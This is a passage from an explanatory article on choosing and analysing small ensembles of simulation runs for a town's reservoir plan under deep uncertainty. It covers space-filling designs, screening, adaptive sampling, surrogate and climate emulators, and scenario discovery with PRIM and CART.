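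Low-discrepancy sequences order the runs so that D\* stays small as more are added. The most familiar are Sobol' sequences. The first parameter's value is the run's number in binary, with its digits reversed and placed after the point. Run 1 becomes 1/2, run 2 (binary 10) becomes 1/4, run 3 becomes 3/4, and run 6 (binary 110) becomes 0.011, or 3/8. Each new value falls in a gap between earlier ones. The other parameters use different rearrangements of the digits, chosen so that the combinations are even too. In Lin and Tang's two-parameter example of this family, the first eight runs put exactly one run in every box of volume one eighth, whether the box is a full-length strip or measures a half by a quarter. The next eight runs do the same, and the sixteen together are even at a finer scale.

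A Sobol' sequence suits a town that is unsure of its budget because the engineers can stop it early or extend it later, although its balance is best when the number of runs is a power of two, such as 128 or 256. With a Latin hypercube, they must choose the number of runs in advance, and adding more later generally leaves the bands unevenly filled.

### Thirty parameters, or three that matter

All these designs lose their advantage in the full space as the number of parameters grows. If the engineers split each of thirty ranges in half, they get about a billion boxes, and 200 runs leave at least 99.99998% of them empty wherever they place the runs. Discrepancy theory also stops giving useful guarantees. For *s* parameters, Lin and Tang state the discrepancy of a low-discrepancy sequence as at most proportional to (log *n*)ˢ/*n*. This bound soon falls quickly with two parameters, but with thirty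 it keeps rising until *n* reaches e³⁰, about ten trillion runs.

Among 200 random runs in thirty dimensions, even the closest two are typically farther apart than the full range of one parameter, so a maximin design has few clumps to separate. It can still increase the distances by moving runs into the corners of the space, but then most parameters take only their extreme values. Lin and Tang call filling a high-dimensional space with few runs "a very ambitious, if not hopeless, undertaking", and recommend designs that spread runs evenly in low-dimensional projections, which show only a few parameters at a time.

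Space-filling designs still work on large problems because of those projections. Suppose again that only three of the town's parameters matter. Ignoring the other 27 columns of a Latin hypercube leaves 200 different scenarios in three dimensions. If each parameter's range is split in half, about 25 scenarios fall in each of the eight resulting boxes. The engineers don't need to know beforehand which three parameters matter.

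A grid lacks this property. Bonham's (2023) dissertation on reservoir rules for the Colorado River, *Empowering Participatory Decision Making Under Deep Uncertainty*, plots 64 runs as a full-factorial grid, which combines eight values of one parameter with eight of another, and as a space-filling Latin hypercube. The grid leaves wide empty strips between its rows and columns. If the plan fails below some level of the first parameter and the second is irrelevant, the grid tests only eight different values of the first and locates the threshold to within a seventh of the range. The Latin hypercube tests 64 values and locates it to within a thirty-second. If both parameters matter equally, the grid is less bad than the plot suggests, since no scenario lies more than about a tenth of a range from a run.

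Agencies often end up with grids because they use every combination of ready-made climate and population projections. Agencies that want to keep their projections can pick a well-spread subset of these combinations with conditioned Latin hypercube sampling or the Kennard–Stone algorithm.

*Robust designs for Gaussian process emulation of computer experiments* (Mak and Joseph, 2025), the most detailed recent comparison, measures how much it helps to spread runs evenly over subsets of the parameters, called projections, as well as over the full space. A Gaussian process is a surrogate model that predicts the result of an untried scenario from the runs already made, giving most weight to the nearest. Mak and Joseph promote two of their own designs. Support points minimise the energy distance, which spreads runs across the whole space and keeps them apart. Projected support points apply a similar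 principle to subsets of the parameters as well.

Mak and Joseph calculated how well a Gaussian process would predict when fitted to runs from each of six designs in five parameters. For each design, they divided the best design's error by that design's error and reported the lowest ratio over many smooth surfaces, so 1 is the best possible score.

| Design | All five parameters matter, 30 runs | Two of five matter, 30 runs | Two of five matter, 120 runs |
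|---|---|---|---|
| Support points | 1.000 | 0.761 | 0.800 |
| Projected support points | 0.938 | 0.876 | 0.855 |
| Maximin Latin hypercube | 0.917 | 0.774 | 0.833 |
| miniMaxPro (minimax in every projection) | 0.915 | 0.765 | 0.629 |
| Minimax | 0.887 | 0.574 | 0.426 |
| MaxPro (maximin in every projection) | 0.823 | 0.772 | 0.775 |

When all five parameters matter, the choice of design changes the error by about a fifth at most. When only two matter, the minimax design's error can be 1.7 times the best design's if both use 30 runs, and 2.3 times if both use 120. In two dimensions, a minimax design of 25 runs looks much like a five-by-five grid, so it also tries few distinct values of each parameter.

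These scores assume that the simulation behaves like a surface drawn from a Gaussian process. Mak and Joseph therefore also fitted surrogates to four standard test functions, including one for the weight of an aircraft wing. Averaged over several run counts, projected support points scored between 0.92 and 0.97 on the four functions, support points between 0.91 and 0.99, and minimax designs between 0.27 and 0.70. Individual scores varied erratically with the number of runs. On one function, support points ranked first with 90 runs but scored 0.741 with 110, and a MaxPro design ranked first with 50. A gap of a few hundredths between two designs therefore means little. The six designs compared did not include random runs or plain Sobol' sequences.

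Mak and Joseph report that uniform designs, which spread runs evenly by minimising a form of discrepancy, can lead to poor Gaussian process predictions. These designs are also slow to construct. A commercial package took several hours to generate one with 100 runs in ten parameters, while generating support points took seconds.

### Finding the few that matter

Engineers who suspect that a few parameters dominate can use some runs to find them, which is called screening. Bonham notes that a few inputs often drive a system's performance, and that dropping the others saves computing later.

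A widely used screening method, proposed by the statistician Max Morris in 1991, changes one parameter at a time from many different starting points. The engineers pick a random scenario and run it. They move one parameter by a fixed step Δ, say half its range, and run again. Keeping that change, they move a second parameter, and so on until all thirty have moved. This path takes 31 runs and gives one elementary effect for each parameter,

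(result after the step − result before the step) / Δ.

They then start again from another random scenario. Four paths take 124 runs and give four elementary effects for each parameter. If a parameter's effects are all near zero, the engineers can probably fix it at a typical value. If the effects are large and similar across paths, this suggests that increasing the parameter consistently pushes the output in one direction. If they vary widely from path to path, either the parameter interacts with others or its effect is nonlinear, and the elementary effects can't be used to distinguish the two.

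If three parameters stand out, the town has 76 runs left to spread over three dimensions. But four paths are a small sample, and a parameter that matters only in a corner of the space can look unimportant. Leakage, for example, makes the rationing rule fail only when rainfall and extraction are both in their worst tenths. The chance that at least one of four random paths changes leakage under those conditions is about 4%. Recording shortage days instead of pass or fail improves the odds of detecting leakage's effect, provided shortages build up gradually before the rule fails.

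Another common rule is to use ten runs per parameter for a first experiment meant to train a Gaussian process, as Loeppky, Sacks and Welch (2009) recommend in *Choosing the Sample Size of a Computer Experiment*. By this rule the town needs 300 runs, 100 more than it can do. If screening has reduced the list to three parameters, it needs 30.

The rule was already circulating in the 1990s, and Loeppky and colleagues gave reasons for it. They argue that prediction accuracy depends on how strongly the result responds to all the parameters together and on how that sensitivity is divided among them. With thirty parameters, prediction is easier when three dominate than when all thirty matter equally. According to the abstract of a 2008 report version, their evidence came mainly from a simulation study, along with two real codes, one for climate and one for a process in cell biology.

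Later work has limited the rule's scope. *A representation theorem for stochastic processes with separable covariance functions* (2017) points out that Loeppky and colleagues drew all the artificial functions in their simulation study from Gaussian processes of one kind, in which the parameters' influences effectively multiply. The number of runs needed for such functions should grow linearly with the number of parameters, so the study could not show whether the rule holds for other functions. The objection does not apply to the two real codes, but two is a small sample.

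*Comparison of Gaussian process modeling software* (2017) found that ten runs per parameter were often too few, giving predictions only slightly better than a linear model's, and used both ten and twenty per parameter in its own tests. Harari and colleagues (2018) call it naive to believe that the number of runs should grow in proportion to the number of parameters. They say the rule works for fairly simple simulations with a moderate number of parameters, but accuracy tends to be poor for complicated or high-dimensional ones. A reservoir simulation with thirty parameters and a flood-release threshold is one of these, so the town should treat even 300 runs as a starting point.

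### Parameters with two settings

Some of the town's uncertainties are yes-or-no questions, with no range to spread runs over: whether a neighbouring town will connect to the reservoir, whether the river treaty will lapse, and whether the paper mill will close. Ten such parameters give 2¹⁰, or 1,024, combinations. A covering array is a short list of runs that includes, for every pair of parameters, each combination of their settings at least once. For ten yes-or-no parameters, six runs are enough (1 means yes, 0 means no).

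| Run | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In run 1 every parameter is "no". In the other five runs each parameter is "yes" exactly three times, and no two parameters use the same three runs. There are ten ways to choose three runs from five, so the design can handle ten parameters. Any two of these choices overlap, so every pair of parameters is "yes" together in some run. Because the choices differ, each parameter is also "yes" in a run where the other is "no". Run 1 covers the case where both are "no". With the same construction, eight runs would handle all thirty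 of the town's parameters if the engineers reduced each one to two values, low and high.

The guarantee involves no probability. If one setting, or one combination of two settings, makes the plan fail regardless of the other settings, at least one of the six runs will fail. Each run contains 45 pairs of settings, so the engineers will need more runs to find out which pair was responsible.

Six runs cannot cover every combination of three settings, because any three parameters have eight combinations. In runs 2 and 3, the neighbouring town connects and the treaty lapses, but the mill also closes, which frees some water. No run has the town connected, the treaty lapsed and the mill still drawing its supply. If the rationing rule fails only in that case, all six runs pass. Twelve runs can contain every combination of any three of the ten parameters, but a failure that needs four settings could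 still go undetected.

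## Choosing each run from the results so far

A space-filling design fixes the parameter values for every run before the simulation produces any results. Engineers who wait for each result before choosing the next run can often learn as much from far fewer runs, because they can skip runs whose outcomes they can already predict. Researchers measure this reduction on computer experiments with known answers by counting how many runs each method needs to reach a given accuracy.

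### Halving the interval

Suppose only average rainfall is uncertain, and the rationing rule fails below some unknown level. The engineers want to locate this tipping point to within a thousandth of the rainfall range. That would take about 1,000 evenly spaced runs, or 125 days on the town's computer. They could instead run the midpoint of the range. If the rule passes there, the tipping point lies in the drier half, and if it fails, in the wetter half. They then run the midpoint of that half, and so on. Ten runs shrink the interval to 1/1,024 of the range in 30 hours. A thousand computers would finish the evenly spaced runs in three hours but wouldn't speed up the halving, because each of its runs depends on the result of the one before.

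The method works because each run settles the outcome for half of the remaining range, which is true only if there is a single tipping point. Suppose the tipping point lies 38% of the way up the range, but the rule also fails between 80% and 82%, where winters are wet enough to force flood releases but too dry to refill the reservoir afterwards. The engineers run 50% (pass), 25% (fail), 37.5% (fail) and 43.75% (pass), and all their later runs fall between the last two values. They locate the tipping point very accurately but never find the second failure region. Ten random runs would have had an 18% chance of hitting it.

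Combining the two methods works better here. Fifty evenly spaced runs, at 1%, 3%, 5% and so on, include one at 81%, which fails. There are now three gaps where one neighbouring run passes and the other fails, and halving each gap five times narrows it to less than a thousandth of the range. The engineers have then found all three boundaries with 65 runs in total. The first fifty runs could still have missed a failure band only 1% wide.

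With two parameters the tipping point becomes a curve, and with thirty it becomes a surface of 29 dimensions. Halving along one line finds a single point on that surface. If the engineers tried two values of each of the other 29 parameters, they would have about 537 million lines to search. *An Adaptive Sampling Algorithm for Level-set Approximation* (2025) treats the search for a failure region as this kind of boundary problem, and argues that only adaptive methods make it feasible when each run takes a lot of computation. With many parameters, engineers also need a way to infer from one run what would happen in nearby scenarios.

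### Predictions with a stated uncertainty

Surrogate models do this. The Gaussian process is the usual choice for small ensembles because it gives both a prediction and a standard deviation for every untried scenario. As Betti, Chatzi and Tiso (2026), in *Efficient regime boundary detection in discontinuous simulation models*, set out the formulas, the prediction and variance for a scenario *x* are

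*ĝ*(*x*) = *k*(*x*)ᵀ *K*⁻¹ *g* and *s*²(*x*) = *k*(*x*, *x*) − *k*(*x*)ᵀ *K*⁻¹ *k*(*x*).

Here *g* lists the results so far, each measured from its expected average. *K* holds the assumed covariance between every pair of runs, and *k*(*x*) the covariance between the new scenario and each run. Suppose the engineers expected about 20 shortage days a year, with a standard deviation of 10, and their only run so far gave 35. For a similar scenario, whose result they expect to have a correlation of 0.9 with that run, the prediction is 20 + 0.9 × 15 = 33.5 days, with a standard deviation of 10 × √(1 − 0.9²) = 4.4. For a very different scenario, with a correlation of 0.1, the prediction is 21.5 days and the standard deviation 9.9, both close to the engineers' original estimates.

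The engineers then fit the surrogate, score many untried scenarios, run the simulation on the one with the highest score, and repeat. The score depends on their purpose. If they always choose the scenario where the surrogate's standard deviation is largest, they will spread their runs out. The variance formula uses the positions of the runs but not their results, so the engineers could choose every run in advance unless they re-estimate the correlations along the way.

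To find where a plan begins to fail, they need a score that also uses the prediction. The straddle rule is one such score:

1.96 *s*(*x*) − |*ĝ*(*x*) − θ|,

where θ is the failure threshold. If the rationing rule fails above 30 shortage days, the similar scenario scores 5.0 and the very different one 11.0. A scenario with a prediction of 60 days and a standard deviation of 10 scores −10.4, because it will almost certainly fail and a run would only confirm it. The engineers therefore run the very different scenario next.

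A standard Gaussian process assumes that the simulation's result changes smoothly, but a flood release that starts at a fixed water level can make shortages jump. Betti and colleagues explain that smooth surrogates blur such jumps and misplace the boundary. Their method trains a classifier to separate passes from failures instead of predicting shortage days, then picks new runs spaced out along the estimated boundary. It often needed fewer runs than other adaptive methods on test functions and on simulations with jumps, and the advantage was larger when the boundary was more curved or there were more parameters. But if engineers put all their new runs along a boundary they have already found, they can miss a separate failure region, as they can with halving.

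### Discarding settings that contradict the past

Some of the town's parameters, such as evaporation, leakage and the rate of silting, helped determine how low the reservoir fell in past droughts. History matching uses records of such past behavior to shrink the parameter space before anyone looks for failures. The name comes from the oil industry, where engineers adjust a model of an oilfield until it reproduces the field's production history.

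Suppose the reservoir fell to 52% of capacity in the worst drought on record. The engineers give the simulation that drought's weather, run it with a few dozen settings of the physical parameters, and fit a Gaussian process to the lowest level reached. For any untried setting they then calculate its implausibility:

*I*(*x*) = |observed − predicted(*x*)| / √(*s*²(*x*) + *e*² + *m*²).

The measurement error is *e*, and *m* allows for flaws in the simulation. If *s*, *e* and *m* are 3, 1 and 4 percentage points, the denominator is 5.1. A setting with a predicted low of 40% scores 2.4, and one with a predicted low of 30% scores 4.3. The usual cut-off is 3, so the engineers keep the first setting and discard the second. They then make new runs in the remaining region, refit the surrogate, which is now more accurate there, and discard again. If they discard everything, either the simulation is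 wrong or they set *m* too low.

A poor surrogate does little harm at the start, because its large *s* keeps the scores low and we discard only settings that are clearly wrong. The gain can still be modest. If five of the town's parameters can be checked against past records, discarding 99% of their combinations is equivalent to cutting each of the five ranges to 40% of its width, or to trimming each of all thirty ranges by only 14%. We can't use past records to rule out a value for how much water the farms will take in forty years. Leakage is a doubtful case because pipes get worse, so a leakage rate that contradicts the last drought may be right for the next one.

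### Runs saved in tests: REDS and ROSS

A surrogate can also save runs after the ensemble is complete. *Scenario Discovery via Rule Extraction* (Arzamasov and Böhm, 2019) describes REDS (Rule Extraction for Discovering Scenarios), which starts from an evenly spread ensemble with a pass or fail for each run. REDS trains a random forest, a surrogate that averages many decision trees, and uses it to label 100,000 new scenarios. PRIM, the rule-finding algorithm that most scenario discovery studies use, then runs on the enlarged set.

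The extra labels help because PRIM repeatedly cuts away slices of the parameter space that contain few failures, and a small ensemble has too few runs in each slice to estimate its failure rate well. In one test problem with five parameters, failures occur in 8% of the space and depend on only two of the parameters. A slice covering a twentieth of one parameter's range holds about 20 of 400 runs. The failure rate among those 20 has a typical error of 6 percentage points, nearly as large as the 8% it estimates. With 100,000 labels from the forest, the typical error falls to 1.4 points, although some of the labels are wrong. Without the forest's labels, PRIM tends to cut away slices where failures are missing only by chance, so it restricts parameters that don't affect failure.

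The full test used 33 problems, 32 of them explicit functions and one a simulation of a small electricity grid with four consumers and one producer. Arzamasov repeated each test 50 times and scored the results on 10,000 fresh scenarios. The table gives averages. The combined score is the area under the curve of density against coverage, and the overlap compares the regions that two repeats of the same study found.

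| | PRIM alone, 400 runs | PRIM alone, 1,600 runs | REDS, 400 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combined score for coverage and density | 41.3 | 49.1 | 49.1 |
| Density of the final region | 81.1% | 91.1% | 92.6% |
| Irrelevant parameters restricted | 2.78 | 2.18 | 0.37 |
| Overlap between repeated studies | 42.6% | 47.2% | 51.0% |

With 400 runs, REDS did about as well as PRIM alone did with 1,600, a saving of 75%. The 2021 published version of *REDS* (Arzamasov and Böhm, 2019) restated the average saving as 50–75%, depending on the quality measure. With either method, two careful studies of the same problem agreed on only about half of the region. REDS also cannot find failures that the original runs missed. If a failure region fills a thousandth of the space, 67% of random ensembles of 400 runs contain no failures, and the forest would then label all 100,000 new scenarios as passes.

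ROSS (Robust Optimal Scenario Selection) reduces the number of runs needed to design a plan, because each scenario dropped from the ensemble saves one run for every candidate plan. *An active learning approach for identifying the smallest subset of informative scenarios* (Giudici, Castelletti and colleagues, 2020) describes the method, which chooses scenarios step by step and aims for the smallest subset that still leads to a robust plan. In a test on the design of an off-grid energy system with diesel generators, renewable sources and storage, ROSS cut computation by between 23% and 84% compared with conventional robust optimisation, depending on how complex the robustness measure was. The informative scenarios came from very small regions of the full set.

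The range of savings matters as much as the largest one. If the town's optimiser tried 1,000 plans in 50 scenarios, it would need 50,000 runs, or 17 years of computing. An 84% saving would reduce that to 2.7 years, but a 23% saving would reduce it only to 13. The test covers a single energy system, and a subset that suits one robustness measure may not suit another.

### Surrogates of a global energy and land model

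GCAM, the Global Change Analysis Model, simulates energy, land, water and the economy in 32 world regions up to 2100. Each scenario takes half an hour to eight hours to run. An earlier study ran all 4,096 high-low combinations of twelve parameters, such as the cost of solar power and the tax on bioenergy. In *Emulating the Global Change Analysis Model with Deep Learning* (2024), Holmes, Jensen and colleagues let nine of the twelve take any value between the low and high settings, drew 4,096 new scenarios with a Latin hypercube, and trained a neural network on 80% of them. The network predicts 44 quantities for each region at 16 dates, or 22,528 numbers per scenario, and is at least 1,000 times faster than GCAM.

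They measured accuracy with *R*², the share of the variation in GCAM's results that the surrogate reproduces. The median *R*² across all outputs was 0.998 on scenarios held out of training. They also made 4,000 further runs to measure how strongly each output responds to small changes in each parameter, and the surrogate reproduced those responses with an *R*² of only 0.812. The surrogate is therefore less reliable for identifying which parameter drives an outcome than the 0.998 suggests.

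In the undated slides *Uncertainty exploration with GCAM*, Snyder, Hutchinson and colleagues report that about 800 runs, rather than 4,096, were enough to train the network. The best training set mixed extreme settings with random ones from the interior of the parameter space. They ask whether present ensembles miss outcomes because of how analysts sample, and propose a loop of training a surrogate, searching it for interesting regions, and then running GCAM itself there.

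Surrogates trained on existing runs have done less well for GCAM. *ML-IAM v1.0* (Shin, Lee and colleagues, 2026) trained three kinds of machine-learning model on 1,120 scenarios from the database behind the UN climate panel's 2022 report, which came from 15 families of models and many unrelated studies. Overall *R*² was 0.971 to 0.985, compared with 0.710 for a linear model. For GCAM, the machine-learning models reached only 0.75 to 0.81. The database holds 186 GCAM scenarios, but only 24 include enough of their inputs to be usable, and even those lack most of the technology data. The two GCAM results are not strictly comparable because the outputs differ, but they suggest that a planned ensemble with complete records matters more than the choice of algorithm.

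The high overall figure also comes from an easy test. Shin and colleagues held back individual regions, not whole scenarios, so for 98% of the test scenarios the training data included another region of the same scenario. They have not tested the models on entirely new scenarios or on values outside the range of the database. Their models also give no uncertainty estimates, so they can't be used with the straddle rule. Gaussian processes do, but Shin and colleagues point out that the computation they need grows with the cube of the number of training points, so they best suit simulations that researchers can run only tens or hundreds of times. The town's reservoir model is one of these.

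### Thousands of years of learned weather

Learned weather and climate models apply the same idea to the atmosphere. Researchers train a neural network on decades of reconstructed past weather, or on the output of a physical climate model, to step the weather forward a few hours at a time. These surrogates have made some very large ensembles possible. *Long-Range Distillation* (2025) ran a learned climate model for 90 years from each of 200 start dates. The 18,000 simulated years took four hours on 96 graphics processors. Some of the runs became unstable, and dropping them left about 15,000 years.

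Paciorek and Cooley (2025), in *Quantifying Very Extreme Precipitation and Temperature Using Huge Ensembles*, generated 10,560 years of weather for the United States with ACE2, a model trained on the historical record. This took about 18 days' worth of computing on a single graphics processor. The simulated extremes went beyond the largest in the 83-year record. The ensemble was long enough that they could read 1-in-1,000-year and 1-in-10,000-year rainfall almost directly from it and check the statistical formulas that engineers normally apply to short records. The most common formula, fitted to each year's wettest day, gave estimates that were much too high, but a fit to only the 499 wettest days at each location agreed well. These results are useful for designing dams, but Paciorek and Cooley warn that for the most extreme events it is difficult or impossible to check whether the learned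 model resembles the real world.

*Surface temperature extremes produced by huge machine learning hindcasts of summer 2023* (Risser, Mahesh and colleagues, 2026) compared a large learned ensemble with observed weather. The ensemble, introduced in *Huge Ensembles Part II* (2024), ran 7,424 forecasts of 15 days each from every day of that summer. That is about 28,000 years of simulated weather, all starting from one summer. The learned ensemble missed 0.6% of the observed heat extremes, while the European weather centre's 50-member physical ensemble missed 5.8%. Size explains much of the improvement, but chance doesn't explain all of the remaining misses. If the real weather were like another member of the learned ensemble, it would fall outside the range of the 7,424 members, at either end, only about 0.03% of the time.

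*Extremes on Rewind* (2026) instead starts from a disaster, such as the 2021 heatwave in the Pacific Northwest, and uses a learned model to generate 1,000 different 66-hour weather sequences that end in it. Planners could use these sequences to study what might lead up to a failure, although some may be physically unrealistic.

### Why cheap runs do not fill the space

A surrogate that runs 1,000 times faster than the simulation allows only ten more parameters at two values each, which takes the town from seven to seventeen. Even at a tenth of a second per scenario, the fastest rate Shin and colleagues report, running all the low-high combinations of thirty parameters would take 3.4 years. Adding a middle value for each parameter would raise that to about 650,000 years.

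The training runs also have to come from the slow simulation. GCAM's surrogate needed about 800 runs for twelve parameters. If the number of runs grew in proportion to the number of parameters, the town would need 2,000 runs for its thirty parameters, or 250 days of computing. Interactions between parameters could push that higher. Labelling a billion scenarios afterwards adds no information about the simulation beyond those runs and the assumptions built into the surrogate about what lies between them.

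The huge weather ensembles mostly sample chance variation in the weather rather than different scenarios. Paciorek and Cooley's 10,560 simulated years all use ocean temperatures from 2001 to 2022, so they show how much the weather can vary by chance in roughly the present climate. The town could use them to estimate how bad a drought might be under those conditions. They don't cover leakage, population or the farms, and a different future climate would need its own ensemble.

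### Where there are no runs

A surrogate errs most where it has no runs to learn from, which is often where the failures are. A Gaussian process partly addresses this because its estimated uncertainty is larger far from the runs. But that estimate assumes that the output varies smoothly with the inputs. If ten evenly spaced rainfall runs happen to miss the flood-release band, a smooth surrogate will interpolate straight across it and give a narrow margin of error.

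Lancelin, Wikner and colleagues (2025) tested the objection in *AI-Boosted Rare Event Sampling to Characterize Extreme Weather*. They used a physical climate model simple enough to run 50,000 times, which gave them the true frequency of rare heatwaves within that model. They then trained a machine-learning model on 100 years of its output and ran that 50,000 times too. The learned model got the frequencies wrong even for heatwaves that occur about once a decade. More runs would not have helped, because the error came from the learned model itself.

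The same flawed surrogate worked well for choosing which simulations to continue. Lancelin and colleagues started 400 simulations with the physical model and paused them at set dates. Each time, they used the surrogate to forecast which simulations were heading towards a heatwave, copied those and stopped some of the others. They then reweighted the simulations to keep the final probabilities unbiased. This reproduced the reference frequencies for events as rare as once in 50,000 years, while 400 ordinary runs were accurate only up to about once in 50 years. The method produced examples of a 1-in-10,000-year heatwave more than 100 times as efficiently as ordinary runs, but the gain in the precision of the estimated probability was closer to tenfold for the rarest heatwaves in France.

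This also eases the conflict between the dam engineer's search for failures and the treasurer's need for an average. If the engineer draws runs at random and keeps track of their weights, the same runs can be used both to find failures and to estimate the average. The results still describe only the climate model, and Lancelin and colleagues do not address how well that model matches the real world.

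Evidence from actual weather is more favourable to surrogates. In *Beyond the record*, Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026) compared four learned models that produce a range of outcomes with the European centre's physical ensemble, using new records set in 2022. On a score that penalises both missed records and false alarms, the learned models were 18–34% better for record heat two days ahead, and 55–62% better for heat far beyond the old record. An earlier assessment had found that three learned models increasingly underestimated records as the margin over the old record grew. Van Velthoven and colleagues reply that each of those models gave a single forecast, and that even a perfect forecast of the average will fall short if researchers look only at cases that turned out extreme.

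However, only 28 such cases occurred, and most of the gain came from fewer false alarms. On those 28 cases, three of the four learned models scored worse than the physical ensemble. Results for wind were mixed. *Weather Emulators at the Frontier of Heat Extremes Predictability* (2026) found that, 10–15 days ahead, learned models led on several standard scores but generally caught fewer episodes of extreme heat than the European centre's physical model, largely because many smooth out the peaks. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) found that two learned models in operational use improved on the physical ensemble by more near tropical cyclones than over the globe as a whole.

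A town that relies on a reservoir needs to know about long dry spells more than single hot days, and AI climate emulators have a worse record on dry spells. Zhang (2026), in *AI Climate Emulators Reproduce Their Parents' Temperature Extremes but Lose Land Memory*, compared three versions of ACE2 with the data each learned from. They largely reproduced the temperature extremes, including the errors of the physical model that supplied the training data for two of them. But all the learned models Zhang tested lost most of the memory of past rainfall that soil moisture normally carries. Dry soil helps one dry month lead to another, so an ensemble from such a model might contain too few long droughts.

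Future climates are a harder test because there are no observations of them. *Benchmarking AIMIP models over the satellite era* (2026) compared eight learned models and found that their results differed far more than those of physical models do. Most correctly showed the upper atmosphere cooling, although nothing in their inputs could have caused it. *Paleoclimate Boundary Conditions as an Out-of-Sample Test for the Forced Response* (2026) tested an ocean surrogate on the climate of 6,000 years ago. The surrogate reproduced the broad patterns but did poorly in the deep ocean, and a better score on the usual measures did not guarantee a better result in this test.

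Retraining a surrogate may correct some of its errors. Bouabid, Hassanzadeh and Ferrari (2026), in *Fine-tuning Earth System Emulators for Accurate Extreme Precipitation Projections*, treated a detailed climate model as if it were reality. Briefly retraining a surrogate on the model's "historical" period corrected the surrogate's heavy rainfall, even for a much warmer climate outside the training data. *How Can Machine Learning Emulators Best Support Climate Science?* (2026) points out that surrogates become harder to validate once they go beyond the physical model they imitate. *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* (2026) notes that even a successful test against simulations held back from training shows agreement with the reference model, not with the Earth.

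The town's engineers can at least check the surrogate against their own simulation by holding back 59 random scenarios, running the simulation on each, and seeing whether the surrogate gives the same pass or fail result. If all 59 agree, the zero-failure bound gives 95% confidence that the surrogate mislabels less than 5% of the space. But the dam engineer's failure region fills only a thousandth of the space, so a surrogate that missed all of it and was right everywhere else would still pass this test 94% of the time.

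## Describing the conditions under which a plan fails

After the runs, the town's engineers have a table of 200 rows, each listing thirty parameter values and whether the rationing rule kept the town supplied. Suppose 40 runs failed. The council can't do much with 40 lists of thirty numbers, but it could act on a sentence such as "the rule fails when average rainfall is below 650 mm and water use is above 150 litres a day". Scenario discovery is the search for such sentences. Nobody knows the true failure region in a real study, so researchers also compare methods on artificial data for which they defined the region themselves.

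### From a table of runs to a scenario

RAND researchers developed scenario discovery in the early 2000s as an alternative to writing narrative scenarios and then simulating them. The engineers first sample the parameter space, for example with a Latin hypercube. They then mark the runs of interest, here those with full supply on fewer than 95% of days. Next, an algorithm finds parameter ranges that contain most of the marked runs and few others. Finally, the engineers describe those ranges as a possible future, in this case one in which the climate dries and residents keep using a lot of water. The literature calls this description a scenario, although it covers a region of the parameter space, not a single setting.

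Most algorithms look for a box, which sets limits on a few parameters and leaves the rest free. Two measures show how well a box fits:

coverage = failures inside the box / all failures

density = failures inside the box / all runs inside the box

The box in the council's sentence spans half the range of each of two parameters, so it occupies a quarter of the space. Suppose 40 of the 200 runs fail, and the box contains 50 runs, of which 35 fail. Its coverage is 35/40, or 88%, and its density is 35/50, or 70%. The base rate, the share of failures in the whole ensemble, is 20%, so failures are 3.5 times as common inside the box as overall. Outside it, 5 of 150 runs fail.

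Coverage and density are each easy to maximise alone. A box around the whole space has 100% coverage but 20% density, while a box around one failed run has 100% density but 2.5% coverage. The description must also be simple enough to use. *Evaluating rule induction algorithms for scenario discovery* (ter Horst, Steinmann and Kwakkel, 2026) reports little agreement on how to measure simplicity, so analysts usually count the boxes and the parameters that each box limits. The paper cites the scenario planner Peter Schwartz's advice to use no more than three or four regions, each built on two or three uncertainties.

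### Peeling and pasting

Jerome Friedman and Nicholas Fisher published the Patient Rule Induction Method (PRIM) in 1999. PRIM starts with a box around all 200 runs and considers cutting a thin slice, say 5% of the runs, from the top or bottom of each parameter's range. Thirty parameters give 60 candidate slices. PRIM removes the slice that leaves the highest density of failures in the remaining box, then repeats the search. If the ten wettest runs contain no failures, cutting them raises the density from 40/200, or 20%, to 40/190, or 21.1%. About 27 such cuts, called peels, shrink the box to 50 runs. The method is "patient" because each peel discards little data, which limits the harm from one poor choice.

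An early peel can turn out to be unnecessary. For example, PRIM might limit the box to rainfall below 600 mm before it limits water use, although most runs between 600 and 650 mm fail when water use is high. After the last peel, PRIM therefore tries adding thin slices back, a step called pasting, and keeps those that improve the box.

The result is a series of boxes, from which the engineers choose one. Their choices might look like this:

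| Runs in the box | Failures in the box | Coverage | Density | Parameters limited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 40 | 100% | 20% | 0 |
| 80 | 39 | 98% | 49% | 2 |
| 50 | 35 | 88% | 70% | 2 |
| 30 | 27 | 68% | 90% | 4 |

An engineer who wants a warning sign that rarely misses a failure would choose the 80-run box. A mayor who wants to show residents a future in which the rule does fail would be better served by the 30-run box, if four conditions are not too many to explain. Bryant (2009) states in *Supporting Robust Decisions with Classification and Data-Mining Algorithms* that no formula can settle this trade-off for every purpose. Researchers can also ask the people who would use the results. In *Evaluating simulation-derived scenarios for effective decision support*, Parker, Srinivasan and colleagues (2015) used behavioural experiments and structured interviews with decision-makers to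 evaluate the output of scenario discovery.

If many failures lie outside the chosen box, the engineers can delete the runs inside it from the table and apply PRIM again to the rest. For the town, that would mean searching for a second box among 150 runs with five failures.

Yes-or-no parameters need a different rule for choosing slices, because the thinnest possible slice is half the runs. Suppose 10 of the 40 failures occur in the 100 runs where the paper mill closes. Removing those runs raises the density of failures to 30%, far more than removing the ten wettest runs does, so the simplest version of PRIM would remove them and lose a quarter of the failures. Kwakkel and Jaxa-Rozen (2016), in *Improving scenario discovery for handling heterogeneous uncertainties and multinomial classified outcomes*, tested a rule that divides the gain in density by the number of runs removed. Under this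 rule, the mill cut scores 0.100 (10 points over 100 runs) and the rainfall cut scores 0.105 (1.05 points over 10 runs), so PRIM removes the wettest runs instead. The rule improved results on published cases and is now the default in the most widely used software.

### Splitting the space as a tree

CART (Classification and Regression Trees), which Leo Breiman and colleagues introduced in 1984, divides the whole space into boxes instead of shrinking a single one. At each step it makes the split that most reduces impurity, a measure of how mixed a group of runs is:

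impurity = 1 − (share that fail)² − (share that pass)².

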